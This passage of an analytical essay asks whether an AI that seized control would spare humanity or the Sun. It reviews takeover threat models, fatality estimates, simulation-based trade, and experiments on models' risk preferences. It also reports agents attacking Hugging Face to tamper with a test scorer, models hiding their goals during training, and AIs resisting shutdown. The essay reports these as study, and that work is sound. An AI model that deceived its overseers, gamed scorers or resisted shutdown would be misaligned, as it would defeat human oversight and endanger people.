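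### Whether slight care is enough

Yudkowsky uses Arnault to show why the size of the solar system wouldn't protect Earth. Arnault has $170 billion, but that doesn't mean he will give a stranger $77. If he spent $77 on a particular biscuit, his wanting it would explain the purchase much better than the size of his fortune. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before buying three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

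Yudkowsky says he means only this by the comparison, and it is hard to dispute. An AI with no interest in people gains a little by taking Earth's light and loses nothing it cares about. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that the AI can use both the Sun and Earth's living things for energy, provided it gets more energy out of each than it spends. He also thinks the AI would see people as a threat, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he expects killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter disagreed, saying that several superintelligent guards for each person would need little energy compared with the people themselves.

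The small share of resources an AI would give up by leaving the Sun alone matters more if the AI cares about people slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain from the extra resources. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in, and being fair to fictional characters. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form in a messy way, as people's do. He could see the chance that it cares a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

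Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is nearly as hard as getting it to share human values in general. He thinks it moderately likely, though, that an AI would care about something rather like humans. But he points out that people who want to preserve nature might still change it a lot, for instance to stop wild animals suffering. An AI might likewise replace people with an improved imitation, which Soares counts as killing them.

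A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a different problem, which is that an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys peaches every time, unless they get tired of peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could like having people around and still prefer a few more galaxies, because each galaxy contains billions of stars.

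Suppose an AI gets utility U(*G*) from *G* galaxies, plus a bonus *b* if people survive on Earth. If sparing those people delays the AI by a year, it ends up with about four fewer galaxies out of 20 billion.

- If U(G) = G, the utility is linear, and the AI spares people only if *b* is more than 4. They have to be worth more to it than four galaxies.
- If U(G) = ln G, every doubling is equally good, and *b* has to be more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. People's survival need only matter about one 3.5-billionth as much to the AI as doubling everything it has.

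Having more resources doesn't make the linear AI more generous. If the universe held ten times as many galaxies, a year's delay would lose it 40 of them, and it would accept the delay only if it valued people more than 40 galaxies. The other AI would give up the same fraction of the galaxies however many there were. An AI with a low ceiling on its utility would be even easier to persuade, since losing the galaxies might not reduce its utility at all.

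Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to devote a billionth of one's resources to something, however large those resources are. He accepted that an AI which cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to keep humans in particular. But people care about other things too, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He thinks it would be natural, though by no means guaranteed, for an AI to respect the wishes of beings who already exist. Another commenter found it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, arguing that giving things fixed shares of its resources, regardless of how else it could use them, would badly damage many of its other abilities.

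A critic also offered a counterexample to Greenblatt's appeal to human behaviour. Greenblatt had asked whether humans in control of the future would destroy aliens who just wanted to stay on their planet. The critic imagined conscious aliens whose entire culture wants to turn itself, children included, into paperclips. Many humans would want to step in over the aliens' objections. Human respect for other beings' wishes may therefore depend on those wishes not being too strange, and an AI might find ours very strange.

 

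The dispute is about whether the AI would trade its care for people against galaxies. If it would, it would accept even the small loss from leaving the Sun alone only if it valued people very highly.

Care for people also protects the Sun only in some forms. An AI that wanted people to stay alive could light their homes with lamps, but one that respected their wishes would have to leave the Sun alone if enough of them objected. For a patient AI bound for other galaxies, sparing the Sun would be a small extra loss, because waiting a year to spare Earth already loses it about 200 billion stars. Greenblatt likewise thinks that giving people a whole star in the long run would be negligible next to the initial delay, unless the AI particularly wants resources close to Earth.

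### What people could offer in trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them for what they produce. In the June 2026 version of *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson models an AI that wants zinc, which humans own and mine. If a government can punish theft and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If people can leave for rival AIs that would treat them better, the AI takes less from them so that they stay.

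After a takeover by a single AI, people can neither punish it nor leave. Thompson argues that the AI may still hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing. Say the AI can steal everything once, which brings in *S*, and then collect a smaller amount *s* in every later period. Or it can tax people and collect *T* in every period, with *T* somewhere between the two. If it values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, taxing is at least as good when

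δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, with S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI systems to be short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

In Thompson's model, even an AI with only one chance to take anything might pay people. They could produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing, so the AI would have to pay in advance to get more. It pays if the discounted value of what they later deliver is at least what it would get by ignoring them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape, and can't count on to think ahead.

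This conclusion depends on the AI having no better use for the land, sunlight and materials that people need. Thompson argues that people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. A superintelligence might have more valuable things to do than mine zinc, for example, and so leave that work to people. Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both parties go on existing, and doesn't show that people can produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

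The result of the zinc example changes if the AI, after seizing everything, can put its own machines on the land and collect 5 in every later period instead of 1. It then gets 10 followed by 5 for ever, which is better than a tax of 4 however patient it is. In general, patience protects people only while they produce more for the AI than their replacements would. A superintelligence that could build a Dyson swarm could very probably build machines that mine more zinc than people do.

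The model applies even less to the Sun, because people don't produce sunlight and the Sun won't shine less if an AI takes its output. An AI that valued human labour would want its workers to have light and food, but lamps could provide the light and grow the food. In Thompson's last case, people who are ignored carry on as before, whereas people ignored by an AI building a swarm would freeze.

### Simulations and repayment

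Some people think an AI might spare humanity because someone else would reward it for doing so. The reward might come from aliens it meets later. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. The reward might also come from parties the AI can never meet or communicate with, if each can predict the other's behaviour. This is called acausal trade.

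Matolcsi's post is a detailed proposal of this sort that relies on simulations. Suppose that some civilisations like ours keep control of their AI and settle a large part of the universe. They could run many convincing simulations of worlds where an AI is about to take over, and watch what it does. If the AI leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and binds itself to this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or tries to check first, it would get at most a computer to run on.

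An AI that takes over the real world can't be sure that it isn't being tested in a simulation. If it wants paperclips, and sparing people would lose it one planet in the real world but gain it ten in a simulation, it should spare them whenever it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is greater than 1 in 11. After committing to spare them, it can still take the rest of the universe.

Matolcsi recognises that the AI may lose time as well as a planet, so the reward would have to be larger. How much larger depends on how often civilisations succeed. Let *q* be the fraction of similar civilisations that keep control of their AI, *x* the share of its resources that each successful one spends on rewards, and *c* the share that an AI in a real takeover gives up by sparing people. If the AI values resources linearly, the offer works when

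qx > (1 − q)c.

Running more simulations makes any given AI more likely to be in one, but it also divides the same reward among more AIs, so the number of simulations doesn't appear here.

Suppose civilisations that succeed in controlling AI give up one part in ten million of their resources, an amount Matolcsi thinks people would readily give. If sparing Earth delays the AI by a year and there are no aliens nearby, at least one civilisation in about 500 has to succeed for sparing Earth to be worthwhile to the AI. If there are aliens nearby and the AI loses as much from the delay as Matolcsi's upper limit, the figure rises to about one in 11. His argument is therefore easier to accept for someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of controlling AI than for someone who thinks failure is nearly certain.

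Soares thinks success may be far rarer than that. He says that a 20% estimate of humanity's chances doesn't imply that 20% of the possible futures from here go well, because the outcome may already be almost settled. If success needed 75 coin tosses in a row to come up heads, there would be about 4 × 10²² failures for every success. A successful civilisation with 10²¹ stars couldn't give one star to each failure even if it gave them all away. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is how often civilisations broadly like ours succeed, perhaps counting from 200 years before they build AI, and he doesn't believe it is nearly that low.

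Soares also doubts that the winners could guess what an unknown AI wanted, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This isn't a serious problem for the simulation version, where the simulators can examine the AI they are simulating, see what it wants, and reward it with planets. He also questions whether the winners would choose to give up resources they could enjoy themselves. Matolcsi replies that only a small group of people would need to be willing, and that he intends to be one of them.

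It is harder to know who else might be running simulations. Matolcsi thinks a successful humanity is the most obvious candidate, but admits that an AI might think of so many others, with such different wishes, that it would ignore them all. It might also refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward. Commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Raemon argued that an AI that didn't yet know who the buyers were would be safest storing scans of people, because it could sell those to almost anyone and could rebuild the solar system later if a buyer wanted it. Greenblatt expected many buyers to care about what people themselves want, which for most people would mean staying physically alive.

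Even if the argument works, it gives an AI little reason to spare the Sun. Matolcsi asks the AI to leave people free on Earth, and he would still give it a smaller reward if it only kept some of them alive. An AI could meet those terms by leaving a gap in its swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, or probably by using good enough lamps. The argument does give the AI a reason to delay building around the Sun. Matolcsi counts large-scale space settlement before the AI has bound itself as a forbidden test of whether it is in a simulation, since it would force the simulators to simulate a much bigger world.

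### How many people might die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He counts deaths that the takeover causes within 300 years, and he counts scanning someone's brain into a computer as a death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection.

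Industrial expansion accounts for most of the risk of extinction. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone would pay them. He thinks there is around a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a great deal, might be racing each other, or might never get round to such a minor aim. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

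He then allows for AIs with stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He expects that sheltering people would delay expansion by less than a year, probably less than a month, and that preserving Earth would probably take less than a year.

A small motive to spare people would do little to protect them if killing them made the takeover more likely to succeed. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds an 8% chance that AIs actively want to kill many people or do something equally bad to them, and a 4% chance that this ends in extinction. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance that everyone dies and expects about 35% of people to die otherwise,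 so the expected death toll is roughly half of all people.

Christiano reaches a similar figure, about a 50% chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths, but he worries most about conflict between AIs. A delay of a few days hardly matters to AIs as a group, but in a war it could decide which of them gets most of the resources. An AI at war could therefore lose far more than one part in billions of the resources by sparing people.

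Greenblatt has changed his estimates more than once. In the comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. In the comments on his own notes, he became less optimistic again and raised the chance that rapid expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, if they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

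Even Greenblatt's more hopeful numbers are little evidence about whether an AI would leave the Sun alone, because he counts people as survivors if they live in shelters while AIs boil the oceans. An AI that protected people this way could also give them artificial light while it took the Sun apart.

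## What can be known now about the wants of an AI that takes over

Whether an AI would spare people, or the Sun, depends on what it wants. Developers can't yet determine a model's goals by examining its internals, but they can reason about what goals training is likely to produce and test today's models.

### Why training leaves the goal open

Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that passes every software test its developers set might want the software to work, the high score, or the approval of whoever set the task. It might also want something else entirely, and write good software only so that nobody retrains it. All four motives earn the same score, so the developers can't tell from the score which one they have produced. After a takeover, an AI that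 wanted its users' software to work might need only a few data centres, but one that had hidden its goal could want anything, including as many minds as possible.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes two ways a learned goal could differ from the intended one. First, a model learns from a finite number of examples, so what it learns will be slightly off. Second, a model might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended goal, in which case its real goal could be almost anything. Grace thinks errors of the first kind may be small. AI systems that learn to draw faces very rarely leave out the nose, and she finds it plausible that AI could learn human values about as well.

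If she is right, a model with only ordinary errors would probably treat the stars as some human would, which could mean anything from leaving them alone to filling the galaxy with happy minds. But an AI that seizes the world against people's will is more likely than most to have been pretending during training, in which case its good behaviour there is little evidence of what it wants.

Training might also produce something less definite than a goal. Grace argues that a system can push towards a result without looking for every possible route to it. An AI might plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without ever considering taking over the world to do it. Such an AI is unlikely to seize power on its own initiative, but if it ended up in charge, it might have no settled view about what to do with a star.

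Even an AI with a definite goal could change it on reflection. Grace says one person might end up with quite different values after long thought, depending on accidents of how the thinking went. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they would still be circular if the agent noticed this and decided to value oranges and pears equally.

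Suppose training leaves an AI wanting to solve as many problems as possible and disliking irreversible changes. These wants would seldom conflict while it worked for people. Once it could dismantle the Sun, it would have to decide which mattered more, and its earlier behaviour wouldn't show which it would choose. An AI might well try to protect its goals from change, but it would still have to compromise on them when they conflict.

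A successor to the AI that takes over may decide what happens to the Sun. The original AI would probably want more capable successors, but it would have to judge their goals from their behaviour, as its own developers had to do with it. It might understand minds well enough to solve this problem, or it might refuse to build anything it couldn't control, like the paperclip AI in Gans's model. An AI in a race with rivals might have to risk building a successor it couldn't control. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing on its attitude to resources, that attitude would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations.

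### What models do when offered more

Researchers can test how a model values larger amounts of something by offering it a gamble. For example, they can have it choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number of tokens for certain, then vary the certain amount until the model switches its choice. A model with linear utility should switch at 10 tokens, and one that values each extra token less than the last should switch at a lower number.

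Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues used this method on nine models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026). In one experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk at $10 but would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble at $10 million. Over the same range, the share a model would give up rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

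These percentages can be used to estimate whether an AI's utility has a ceiling. Suppose an agent starts with nothing, cares only about money, and gives up the same percentage on this gamble at every scale. If every doubling of its money is equally good, that percentage is about 13%. Its utility has a ceiling if it gives up more than that, and otherwise it has none. By this rule, Sonnet 5's utility would have a ceiling, since it gave up 24%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's would not, since it gave up 8%. But the rule applies to the models only loosely, because their percentages changed with the stakes, and $10 million is tiny compared with the output of a star.

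Forethought gives an example of how misleading small gambles can be. An AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.000001w)

is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so at that scale it looks linear. Yet about $3.94 million would persuade it not to attempt a takeover, on the same odds at which Forethought's more cautious AI accepted $394. Gambles worth $10 million would show that this AI's utility levels off. They wouldn't show it for an AI that was 98% satisfied by $4 trillion, although $4 trillion is far less than the world economy produces in a year. A model could therefore pass for linear in every test anyone can afford and still have no use for a Dyson swarm.

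Money may mean little to a language model, so Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that their tokens would determine other rewards, such as how many extra processor cores they or another AI would receive. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices didn't change. Sonnet 5 stayed neutral about its own tokens, while Opus 5 became more cautious. Across all the beneficiaries and rewards, which included money for a person and steering an AI towards helpfulness, 20 comparisons showed a reliable shift. Of those, 18 were towards the certain option and the other two were very small. So attaching processor cores to the tokens didn't make the models noticeably keener to gamble for more. But a model that badly wanted some cores might also take the safe option, so this isn't evidence that the models wanted few cores.

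Another test offered the models a choice about how many decisions they could make without human review. They could take a guaranteed number or a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10 decisions in every 100, for an average of 45. In one run, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average was higher.

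An AI that reasoned about stars the way those two models reasoned about autonomy would behave as if it had linear utility. But the two models may simply have treated the question as arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models calculated the average and ignored the story more often than older ones did. Among GPT replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often based their choice on the story instead.

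The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how a model responds. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the autonomy question 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, and 1% of the time when it described the certain option first. Mikaelson and colleagues left this model out of their main analysis. They also warn that answers to lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own, and that they tested only even odds. A takeover could instead involve a small chance of an enormous gain.

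Other experiments have found more caution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on an investment task and found that all were risk-averse, though to different degrees, and that their answers changed with the prompt. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more cautious. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its willingness to take risks. This caution is weak evidence about an AI that takes over, because the training that produced it presumably failed in that AI, at least in part.

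### Whether developers could train the appetite away

Developers might instead train an AI directly to care less about extra resources. They could safely train it only on small gambles, and would then have to hope that the training still worked when the AI had a chance to take over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it a choice between cooperating with people for a modest reward and rebelling for a smaller chance of an astronomical one.

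The model cooperated about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training on examples of cautious choices. Two other methods gave 52% and 39%. The stakes in the final test were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. By comparison, the light of every star within reach is only about 30 orders of magnitude greater than the sunlight that reaches Earth.

This is encouraging evidence that a lesson about small sums can affect answers about very large ones. But the astronomical prize was a number in a prompt, with a note on what it could buy. An AI that really could take the Sun would have much more reason to work out what it wanted. Even the best versions chose to rebel about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues consider far too often for a safeguard.

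Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make caution part of a model's general character. They described an agent whose utility levels off as in Forethought's example, and trained four models to behave like that agent without showing them the format of the test. These models were competitive with models trained on the test format. On unfamiliar problems, character training worked better for two of the four models. An AI that only pretended to accept the character could pass the same tests.

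### Which motives training seems to favour

Current models seem to have fairly orderly preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between pairs of outcomes, and researchers tried to predict the choices by giving each outcome a single utility. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the same approach predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing, averaged over seven models. But as that paper's title indicates, a ranking that predicts a model's choices may not describe what motivates it to act.

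The experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) come closer to testing motives, because the models had to perform the tasks they chose. The 20 models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also liked tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when left to write freely. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. If that trend continues, a superintelligence may have very definite wants. But the experiments tested which kinds of task the models preferred, not how much of each they wanted. An AI that prefers interesting problems might be content with a few, or might want a solar mass of computers to work on them.

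Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as solving a problem, might encourage more worrying motives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, an AI safety organisation, suggested this kind of training on mathematics and coding could partly explain why models sometimes act to preserve themselves. Staying switched on takes few resources, so this is weak evidence that the training makes models want more of them.

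A direct test of reinforcement learning's effect would compare copies of the same model from before and after that training. Researchers could offer each copy more computing power than its task needed and count how often it took the surplus. Mikaelson and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in many other ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about AI motives outside a questionnaire. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary published under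 the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted shared infrastructure or login details.

This fits the idea that resources are useful for many goals, since some agents sought infrastructure to pass a test. It also suggests that their goal was limited, because an agent can't do better than pass. But Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning in their experiments may not give its real reasons. Somebody else also controlled how the agents' task was scored. An AI that had taken over could set its own score, and nobody knows whether these agents would have stopped if they could do that.

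### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, uses an AI's wish for high scores as its main example. If an AI wants a grader to give it the top score, developers can arrange that using almost no resources. Refusing could give the AI a reason to deceive them or take over, even though it wanted very little. The proposal compares such wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would lead most people to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

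Redwood illustrates the danger with a story by Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, about an AI called Alex that seeks reward. Developers catch Alex misbehaving and penalise it, but each round of penalties makes it better at avoiding detection rather than more honest. Eventually Alex becomes confident that it can seize permanent control of its reward. In Redwood's version, the developers find out what Alex wants and give it nearly all of it after every task, unless they catch it undermining their control. Alex then has little to gain by taking over.

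Redwood proposes a way to find out how much reward would be enough. The developers choose a realistic task, a neutral outcome (such as no payment), and how satisfied they want the AI to be, say 99%. Then they look for a reward that the AI values about as much as a lottery with a 99% chance of its favourite reward that they can easily provide and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the favourite has a utility of 1, this reward has a utility of 0.99. They repeat this for other tasks, and must deliver the rewards so that the AI has reason to believe them. They can also add a small bonus for good work.

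If all the AI's unintended wants are cheap, it should attempt a takeover only when

chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise.

An AI that was 90% sure of the developers would therefore cooperate unless it thought it had at least an 89% chance of success.

The method works best for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task. If an AI wants them to keep a permanent copy of it, they can't honestly run the lottery repeatedly, because they either keep the copy or they don't. An AI might also hide a want it thought its developers would disapprove of. In Redwood's trial of a version of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of this kind, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a charity donation.

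The proposal fails if the AI also has wants that are hard to satisfy. Redwood gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy wants were met, the ambitious ones would direct nearly everything it did, though it would still be afraid of losing its rewards. The proposal also fails if the AI is nearly certain, rightly or wrongly, that it can take over, or if it doesn't trust its developers, who control much of what it learns about the world. Redwood doesn't expect the proposal to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than people.

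Even where the lottery works, it provides little evidence about whether an AI would want the Sun, because the top of its scale is the best thing that developers can cheaply provide. An AI could be 99% satisfied on that scale and still much prefer to have a galaxy.

### Which AIs are likely to take over

Predicting what happens to the Sun requires knowing what the AI that takes over wants, which may differ from what the average AI wants. This is because an AI with linear utility would attempt a takeover at much worse odds than an AI whose utility has a low ceiling, as Forethought's example of paying AIs to cooperate illustrated.

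Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the AIs in a position to take over have insatiable wants and half have satiable ones. Suppose also that 10% of the insatiable AIs take over, but only 2% of the satiable ones do. The chance that an AI which took over is insatiable is then

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83.

The result depends on the starting share of each kind of AI and on how many times more often insatiable AIs take over. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions about these.

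| Assumption | Insatiable AIs at the start | Insatiable AIs that take over | Satiable AIs that take over | Chance that the AI that took over is insatiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50% | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Insatiable wants are rare | 10% | 10% | 2% | 36% |
| Cheap rewards persuade most satiable AIs to cooperate | 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Both kinds are almost sure to succeed | 50% | 90% | 80% | 53% |
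| Satiable AIs have strong reasons of their own to take over | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The third row shows that if Redwood's proposal worked, there would be fewer takeovers, but any that still happened would be more likely to be the work of an AI that wanted the stars. In the fourth row, success is so likely that an AI needs hardly any ambition to try, so a takeover reveals little about what the AI wants.

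The odds that the AI in charge is insatiable depend on how often each kind succeeds, which may differ from how often it tries. Suppose half of the insatiable AIs attempt a takeover and a fifth of those attempts succeed, so 10% take over, as in the original example. If only a tenth of the satiable AIs try, but they wait for a good opportunity and succeed nine times out of ten, 9% of them take over. The chance that the AI in charge is insatiable then falls to about 53%. But the first AI to succeed may leave no opportunity for the rest, which would favour those that didn't wait.

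Selection for risk-taking is also better evidence of how strongly an AI wants resources than of whether its wants are technically insatiable. AIs that gamble on a takeover to get resources still have a great deal to gain from more of them, so they are the most likely to think the Sun is worth some effort.

This argument assumes that an AI takes over to get more resources. An AI might instead take over because its developers are about to shut it down. If it expects to get nothing by cooperating, attempting a takeover is better even with a 5% chance of survival, however little it wants afterward. Forethought similarly argues that misaligned AIs in general have little to lose by rebelling if people would otherwise modify them or switch them off. An AI that seeks reward could have the same incentive if developers refused to give it any. Such motives could make satiable AIs take over as often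 as insatiable ones, as in the last row of the table.

Once in control, such an AI might need only a small part of Earth's energy to prevent anyone from switching it off, or to give itself the highest possible score. Whether it would stop there depends on exactly what it wants. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) mentions an AI that hacks itself to set its own reward to the maximum. It might still want to survive for a very long time, or to run many fast copies of itself, and so use far more of Earth than its score requires. An AI that only wanted a top score on its current task would have no such reason to continue.

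The selection argument gives some reason to expect an ambitious AI, but its strength depends on why AIs take over. If most takeovers are gambles for resources, ambitious AIs will be heavily overrepresented among the AIs that take over. If most are attempts to escape shutdown or secure a reward, the AI in charge may be little more ambitious than the average AI.

### What simple models leave out

Researchers can't test these predictions by experiment, because that would require letting AIs take over the world. Mathematical models are an alternative, but Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a model simple enough to analyse would be informative. They ask what a model would have to include to test the usual arguments for the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

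They compare this to predicting whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can test that explanation without being accurate in every respect, but it must include the Moon's motion. Similarly, a model of an AI that takes the world apart for resources must make it possible for the AI to take almost anything apart. The model can't represent the things people care about with simple labels, such as one action called "help" and another called "harm", because the argument depends on those things being hard to define. Human extinction must also be a possible outcome in the model.

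The model also needs some way for the AI to get around restrictions. It might contain other agents that the AI could persuade, or let the AI copy itself. The restrictions might be physical parts of the model's world that the AI could break, or that world might work in ways that the AI's designers didn't know about.

For a rigorous result, experts would also need to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is close to the best. The real world has every other feature on the list, but nobody can solve it in this sense. People can solve some versions of poker and many small problems with a few states and actions, but these leave out most of what the argument depends on. Each feature makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model could have all of them and still be simple enough to analyse.

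The same difficulty affects the evidence about the Sun. In the earlier asteroid example of Turner's theorems, the AI has three possible outcomes and can't discover a fourth. In the experiments with gambles, a model can accept or refuse its tokens, but it can't copy itself, change the rules or take the token machine apart for parts. Experiments in richer worlds with more capable AIs would avoid some of these limits, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that this could mean building the systems people are worried about. They think researchers might still be able to divide the problem into parts simple enough to study separately. One such part is whether caution learned from $100 gambles survives when the prize is a galaxy. So far, it does about 70% of the time in a small model given only a written description of the prize.

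## What the search for engineered stars shows

Astronomy might also provide evidence about what AIs do with stars. If other civilisations have lost control to AIs, and those AIs usually enclose stars, some stars or galaxies should look altered. Astronomers have searched for such changes since the 1980s and found no convincing case.

### The expected sign

The main sign of a Dyson swarm would be its waste heat. The Sun shines most strongly in visible light, at a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres. A swarm at 300 kelvin would radiate most strongly at about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, and a swarm at 100 kelvin would do so at about 29 micrometres. A half-enclosed star would therefore look half as bright as expected in visible light and far brighter than expected in the infrared.

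Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, describe a civilisation's energy use with four quantities, each a fraction of the available starlight. Since energy is conserved,

α + ε = γ + ν,

where α is the starlight it absorbs, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat and ν is energy it disposes of in some other way, such as a beam. Infrared searches measure γ, so they would miss an AI that stored most of its energy or sent it elsewhere.

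Dust is a bigger problem in practice because, like a swarm, it absorbs starlight and gives it off again as infrared. A swarm and a thin disc of dust can therefore look exactly the same in brightness measurements. Infrared brightness can rule out a large warm swarm, but it can't prove that one exists.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

An AI that spread from star to star could fill its galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, machines could cross 100,000 light-years in a million years, and most large galaxies are billions of years old. Griffith and colleagues cite the astronomer Michael Hart, who used this reasoning in 1975 to argue that humans are alone in the Milky Way. His reasoning implies that most galaxies should be either empty of spacefaring species or full of them.

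Griffith and colleagues looked for galaxies full of engineered stars in data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. They estimate that their search covered about 100,000 galaxies, compared with 163 in the only earlier published search of this kind. To get a cautious upper limit, they treated every galaxy as if it contained no dust and counted all its excess infrared as possible waste heat.

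Griffith and colleagues searched 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were consistent with turning more than 50% into heat, and the researchers presume that all fifty are natural galaxies where dust surrounds many young stars. If the survey would have caught every galaxy above 85%, finding none implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 is above that limit.

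That is strong evidence against AIs commonly enclosing whole galaxies in warm swarms, but much weaker evidence against partial enclosure. A dusty spiral galaxy with a fifth of its stars enclosed might look ordinary, and a galaxy with a million of its 100 billion stars enclosed certainly would.

### Seven candidate stars

Finding an AI that took its own star and a few neighbours requires looking at individual stars. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, first examined more than 100 million stars and in 2022 published upper limits on how many could have a partial swarm. In the most favourable case, the limit was about one star in 100,000. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even this limit would allow a million partial swarms.

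Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began the project's next search, *Project Hephaistos*, with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (nearly 1,000 light-years). They combined WISE data with measurements from the 2MASS infrared survey and Gaia, a satellite that measures stars' positions and distances. They then compared the stars with models of swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin that blocked at least 10% of the star's light.

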